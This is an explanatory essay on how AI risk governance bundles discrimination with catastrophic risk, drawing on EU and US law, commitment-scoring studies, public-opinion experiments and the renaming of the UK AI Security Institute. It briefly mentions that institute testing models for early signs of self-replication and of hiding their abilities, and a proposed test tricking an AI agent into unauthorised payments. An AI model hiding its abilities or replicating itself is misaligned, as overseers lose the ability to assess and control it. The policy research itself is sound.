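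Laws that require documents about discrimination or catastrophe can both fail when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, New York City has required many employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law and how many were exempt. Illinois's auditors may face a smaller version of this problem where a framework lets a developer decide whether a rule applies.

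The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that the person can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. This makes part of the "transparency" that companies promise voluntarily a legal duty.

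The EU's AI Act will add duties aimed directly at biased systems. It classifies most AI for judging creditworthiness or selecting job applicants as "high-risk". Providers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

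### How Europe's code of practice ranks risks

The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began sooner, in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined 3% of it, or €1.5 billion.

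Most leading developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act. The Code requires signatories to treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must analyse each risk, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and reduce it to that level.

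The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved it to a secondary list of risks for developers to consider. The rights group CDT Europe objected that this made protection of fundamental rights optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained that the drafters were narrowing a law that parliament and governments had already agreed on. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process over the lack of protection for reliable information.

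The drafters, independent experts appointed by the Commission, based the distinction on the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple credit-scoring formula can discriminate as badly as a leading chatbot, with the damage depending largely on who uses the system and for what, but few simple programs could help someone design a virus.

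Their critics can point to the same definition, which counts negative effects on fundamental rights among the harms that make a risk systemic. The Act's introductory text also mentions harmful bias and discrimination in discussing these models. The disagreement is over the word "specific". Discrimination doesn't qualify if the word covers only risks that advanced models alone create, but it might if the word also covers risks that such models spread much further, since thousands of lenders and employers could build on one biased model.

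The final text of the Code is a compromise. A signatory must consider fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, when it looks for further systemic risks, but it decides for itself whether any risk to those rights qualifies. The Code already classifies weapons risks as systemic. It never states that one risk is worse than another, but it ranks them in effect by requiring every signatory to work on four of them, including weapons.

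The case for leaving discrimination to other rules was stronger in 2025, when the high-risk duties were about a year away. The Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027. Until then, Europeans must rely on privacy and equality law for protection against biased lending models, while the Commission can already fine a developer that neglects the risk of biological weapons.

### Customers and investors

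Customers can enforce a promise if they get it into a contract. If a bank's agreement with Microsoft included the company's promised attestation about NIST's risk framework, the bank could claim damages or end the agreement if the attestation proved false. The bank's loan applicants generally could not, because they are not parties to the contract. People at risk from a biological attack have even less connection to it. Contracts therefore protect against the risks that buyers worry about, which are mostly security failures, inaccuracy and their own legal exposure.

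A contract can also weaken a public rule. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

Investors have a legal claim when a company misleads them about something that affects the value of their shares. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for falsely claiming to use AI. Those claims were about what the technology could do, but the same law covers safety claims that matter to investors. Anthropic's statement that it had reached its AI research threshold appeared in a securities filing, so it carries more legal risk for the company than the same words would in a blog post. But the law protects investors' money, so a company with poor safeguards could comply by telling shareholders the truth about them.

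### Promises that only the public can check

Many commitments have no legal force, so researchers have tried to hold companies to them by scoring their compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues graded 16 companies on eight promises that each had made to the Biden administration in 2023 or 2024. They broke each promise into smaller items and looked for public evidence that the company had done them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

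Companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. This promise matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because a thief with the weights could copy the model and remove its filters. But a company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping attackers. A zero means that outsiders have no evidence of compliance, so some of those 11 companies may have kept their word.

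The 2024 Seoul commitments also combined easier and harder promises. The easiest was to publish a framework, and most signatories eventually did. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that companies were much less willing to include the detail they had promised. For example, the signatories had agreed to assign internal responsibility for severe risks, but the median framework scored zero for naming an executive in charge of risk. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a role in detail.

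In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the transparency promise it made in Seoul, because it had published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available in March. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and Google faced no penalty. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model, so a similar delay there could lead to a fine.

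Across both sets of pledges, companies have the best record on promises to publish something, which cost little and which anyone can verify. Their record is weakest on promises that are expensive, limit future decisions or concern something the company keeps secret. OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for long-term safety research met all three conditions. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring method, because scorers can see publication far more easily than security or spending. The new state laws have a similar bias, since a prosecutor can prove that a report is missing much more easily than that a safeguard is too weak.

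## Does the grouping itself change what is done

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a company's safeguards would change if it grouped its AI risks differently. Bundling could plausibly cause work on one risk to take money and attention from another. It could also let progress on easy risks hide the neglect of hard ones, or let the same staff, tests and public concern reduce both kinds of risk. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from opinion experiments, maps of which researchers work together, and a British institute that narrowed its remit in 2025.

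### Crowding out

The case for crowding out has four premises:

1. A company that gives several risks to one team also gives that team a limited budget.
2. Managers reward results they can measure.
3. Some risks are much easier to measure than others.
4. An hour spent on one risk is an hour the team can't spend on another.

If all four conditions hold, effort shifts towards the measurable risks, even when everyone on the team thinks the other risks are worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed this theory for any employee with more than one task in their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*.

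Suppose a team tests models for bias, which its manager can measure, and for help with biological weapons, which she can't. The staff will do some of both without a bonus. Let B₁ be the value of an extra hour of bias testing, B₂ the value of an extra hour of weapons testing, and *k* the number of hours that leave weapons testing for each hour added to bias testing. A bonus for bias testing is worth paying only if

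B₁ − *k*B₂ > 0

If *k* is 0.5 and an hour of weapons testing is worth three times as much as an hour of bias testing, the result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the manager would do better to pay no bonus.

Under Holmström and Milgrom's theory, work on bias should often take resources from work on catastrophic risk, because bias is easier to measure. People usually worry about the reverse. Holmström and Milgrom proposed giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, which is an argument for separate teams as well as separate documents.

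The best objection is that *k* may be zero or even negative. A team that has built software for questioning a model thousands of times can use it to look for both biased and dangerous answers, so funding one kind of test makes the other cheaper. Budgets can also grow, so new spending, such as OpenAI's on monitoring, need not take money from work on bias.

### Cover

A hypothetical ratings agency scores companies on eight equally weighted principles. Company A fully meets seven but ignores the eighth, which requires preventing help with weapons. Company B does fairly well on all eight.

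| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first seven principles | 100% | 80% |
| Preventing help with weapons | 0% | 80% |
| Average score | 87.5% | 80% |
| Rule requiring at least 50% on every principle | Fails | Passes |

Company A has the better average although it has done nothing about weapons, the gravest risk on the list. The agency could reverse the order without setting a minimum by giving weapons more than 20% of the total weight, instead of the 12.5% they get under equal weighting. But it would then have to defend a judgement about how much worse weapons are than the other risks, which it can avoid by weighting them equally.

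An average score can mislead readers without changing what a company does. A good total can weaken safeguards by hiding a neglected risk only if customers or regulators look mostly at the total, managers know that they do, and the neglected risk is expensive to address. The third condition often holds, but the first two are harder to establish. In Wang and colleagues' grading of the White House commitments, anyone who read only the average would have missed how badly companies did on protecting model weights, but the researchers published both figures.

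The main objection is that a list can also expose neglect. A reader who sees a zero beside "weapons" learns more than one who reads a document on fairness that never mentions them. On this view, the harm comes from publishing only a total, and a company could keep its single list if it reported on each item.

Setting a minimum for every risk has problems too. A handbag maker would have to produce evidence about pathogens or fail. Companies would also have little reason to go beyond 50%, and they could easily claim to have reached the minimum for a risk that nobody can measure well.

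### Mutual support

The hypothesis of mutual support assumes that some safeguards work against both kinds of risk, that people who work on both learn things they would otherwise miss, and that public concern about one harm makes it easier to fund work on the other. Incident reporting is an example of such a safeguard, because a company that investigates users' complaints properly might discover bias in a product or an attempt to misuse it.

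The harms themselves may also be linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage today's systems do to society and politics can make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, a population that has learned to distrust official information might respond badly to an engineered pandemic. If the argument is right, some work on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk. The paper proposes mechanisms for the link but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

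Safeguards can interfere with each other during training. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models' predictions biased against marginalised groups. It also cites a proof that making a model both private and robust is harder than making it either one alone. These conflicts resemble the trade-offs between privacy, fairness, safety and accuracy in Stanford HAI's index.

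The evidence counts against the idea that progress on one aim automatically helps the rest, but it doesn't show that a company should separate its teams. If a filter for dangerous requests also blocks harmless questions from one ethnic group, a joint team might notice before release, while separate teams might each report success.

### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of this debate, whether frightening news about the distant future makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.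 The items came from real news stories, and ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on how people saw immediate harms were less consistent.

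| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

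The researchers needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur among the 4,800 people in the third experiment. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias. But these ratings are a poor test of a trade-off, because someone can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while money spent on one can't be spent on the other. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language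 Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise accepts the result for individuals but treats the question as still open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Does talk of catastrophe sideline rights?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe are mostly concerned with institutions. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a line that the editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The researcher Timnit Gebru has argued that some of the people warning about the end of humanity also invest heavily in AI companies. If governments listen mainly to them, people who have lost a job or a loan because of a faulty model may get less attention.

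*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns this criticism into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

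They reply that other causes explain the effects better. ChatGPT's success explains the surge in investment more simply, and tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries without predicting the end of the world. Companies also respond quickly to present harms that embarrass them. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor likewise signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

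Some of this evidence is out of date. California has since enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, although it didn't repeal any protection against discrimination. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald, who found in 2023 that online searches about AI ethics and funding for ethics groups had held steady or grown. But the AI boom could have increased both even if talk of catastrophe slowed their growth. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale AI risks.

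Even so, the reply shows that the critics have not established that talk of catastrophe causes the neglect they describe. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are likely. A company that worries about bias might spend its money cleaning its training data, which may do little to prevent a loss of control.

The critics' best example is probably the European code of practice. Its drafters weakened a duty, at least on paper, by moving large-scale discrimination to a secondary list.

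### Two separate research communities

Safety and ethics researchers seem to work mostly within their own fields, which suggests that mutual support is not yet common. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, then mapped who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields.

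That figure makes the divide look wider than some of the researchers' other results do. In the same map, 51% of authors had published work with keywords from both fields. The researchers also stress that the link between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But that share was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors. The distances between researchers are better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

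*Bridging the Gap* examined what such papers say about the other field. It used a language model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, with 272 of them also checked by hand. It classed 95.4% as "disengaged", but this doesn't mean they were hostile, because the category includes any paper that had no reason to discuss the other field, such as a technical study of how a model handles noisy images. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's position outright, and 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two fields.

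Many of those 59 papers were about whose values an AI system should follow, but none dealt with making models robust against attack, a subject in about a fifth of the disengaged papers. This suggests that work connecting the fields mostly discusses aims and seldom the engineering that a shared safeguard would need. There is no obvious technical barrier to sharing that engineering. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, that auditors could search for bias with tools that safety researchers built to inspect a model's inner workings.

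Neither study can show what happens inside a company, where two colleagues can share a budget and a testing system without writing a paper together. *Bridging the Gap* also leaves funding out of its scope. It suggests that the separation may have a benefit, since two independent groups may find problems that a merged one would overlook.

### The UK institute that dropped bias

Some of the best evidence could come from natural experiments, in which an organisation changes its grouping for its own reasons and researchers compare what it did before and after. The British government made such a change on 14 February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests leading models, often before their release.

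When the institute launched in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would now "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work on criminal misuse.

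| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 23 in February 2024, over 30 in May 2024 | Over 100 by mid-2026 |
| Funding | £100 million in start-up money for its predecessor in 2023 | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Research grants | £8.5 million earmarked | Over £15 million |
| Main published tests | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, autonomy | The same subjects, plus early signs of self-replication and of models hiding their abilities |
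| Work on society | Tests of "impacts on society" | Research on persuasion and on society's resilience |
| Bias | Within the original aim | Outside the focus |

The institute was already growing quickly when it dropped one subject, so the large increase in its work on the others may not be due to crowding out. In *Third progress report*, its chair, Hogarth (2024), planned to have 50–60 technical researchers by the end of that year. The start-up money was not an annual budget, so these figures don't show whether yearly funding rose or fell when the name changed.

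The institute may also have had little work on bias to give up. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced test results on four subjects, none of them bias. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) added that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". If he was right, the government changed the institute's name much more than its work, and we could learn little about bundling from a small effect on its output.

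Some research on society continued. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, and the AI Security Institute still names human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. The narrower remit therefore excluded bias in particular but left room for other social questions that are easier to describe as security issues.

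Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, said he was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute criticised the closer ties with defence and national security in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*.

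The government replied that other programmes dealt with bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) named his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are trustworthy. When the challenge opened in 2023, the government offered up to £400,000, or about 0.6% of what the institute now receives in a year. This suggests that work on bias is poorly funded, but the figure leaves out other British spending on the subject, such as assurance work and equality regulators.

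The October 2026 funding shows the government's current priorities. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four investments under AI security, worth £415 million in total. They cover biological threats, the institute itself and two cyber-defence projects, and none is specifically for bias. The government might have made the same four investments if the institute had kept its old name, because AI's hacking and biological abilities had grown so much in the meantime.

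To learn more from this case, researchers would need to know how many people worked on bias at the institute in 2024, what they did next, and whether the department hired anyone to replace them.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Any comparison between organisations that bundle risks and organisations that separate them has to deal with at least four other explanations.

The law is the most obvious alternative explanation for differences in practice. If a bank has better bias tests than a developer, its legal duties may be the reason, rather than the headings in its AI principles.

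How easy a risk is to measure can also affect both its grouping and its safeguard. A company that has a good test for a risk can set a threshold, give the risk its own section and report the results. The section then seems to have led to the test, although the test came first.

NVIDIA and Cohere, which cover discrimination in their frontier safety frameworks, scored lower than Anthropic and OpenAI in Stelling and colleagues' ratings. But Anthropic and OpenAI also build some of the most capable models, so they have more reason to write detailed rules on catastrophic risk. The scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the gap comes from this difference and how much from including discrimination.

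Finally, politics can change an organisation's categories and its spending at the same time. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which covered bias among other harms. Google rewrote its principles and Britain renamed its institute the following month. The later fall in the share of organisations that told McKinsey they were mitigating fairness risks may or may not have had the same political cause.

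### A study that could isolate the effect

Research on pollution is a useful model. Downar and colleagues (2021), cited by Saeri and colleagues, found that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, the companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

The comparison with peers is what makes the result persuasive. Emissions might have fallen anyway because of a recession or cleaner technology. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

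effect = (change in companies under the rule) − (change in similar companies outside it)

If British emissions fell by 10% and those of European peers by 2%, the estimated effect would be −10 − (−2), or −8 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups' emissions would have followed the same path without the rule, which researchers can partly check by comparing the years before it. Europe's carbon market already recorded emissions for both groups, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the new reports to find out whether reporting had reduced emissions.

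The British rule changed whether companies reported, not how they grouped what they reported. A financial regulator could test the effect of grouping by asking several hundred lenders to report on the same AI risks. A randomly chosen half would give each risk its own owner, budget and test results. The other half would put all the risks under one heading with one owner and one budget. Both forms would have to ask for the same amount of information, so that the study doesn't just measure the effect of more paperwork. Random assignment should make the law, politics and type of company about the same in both groups.

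Most lenders have little to do with biological weapons, so the study would need another rare and severe risk to compare with bias, such as an AI agent that sends thousands of unauthorised payments. To measure the results, outside testers could submit pairs of fictional loan applications that differed only in the applicant's ethnicity, and try to trick the agent into making such payments in a copy of the lender's system. Inspectors would record the hours staff spent on each risk. The three hypotheses predict different results from separating the risks.

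| Hypothesis | Work on bias | Work on the rare risk | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Falls | Rises | About the same |
| Cover | About the same | Rises | Rises |
| Mutual support | Less effective for the same money | Less effective for the same money | About the same, with more duplication |

The number of companies matters a great deal. Suppose the regulator wanted to detect an 8% difference in hours of testing, and companies' results typically varied by 30% around the average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

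2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 8)² ≈ 220 companies

There are enough lenders for that, but only about a dozen developers have published frontier safety frameworks. The new state laws don't provide a comparison group either, since the same large developers will mostly fall under the rules in California, New York and Illinois. A developer could run the experiment internally over several years. It would randomly assign some model releases to a joint review of bias and misuse and others to two separate reviews with the same total budget. An outside evaluator would then count the problems each kind of review missed.
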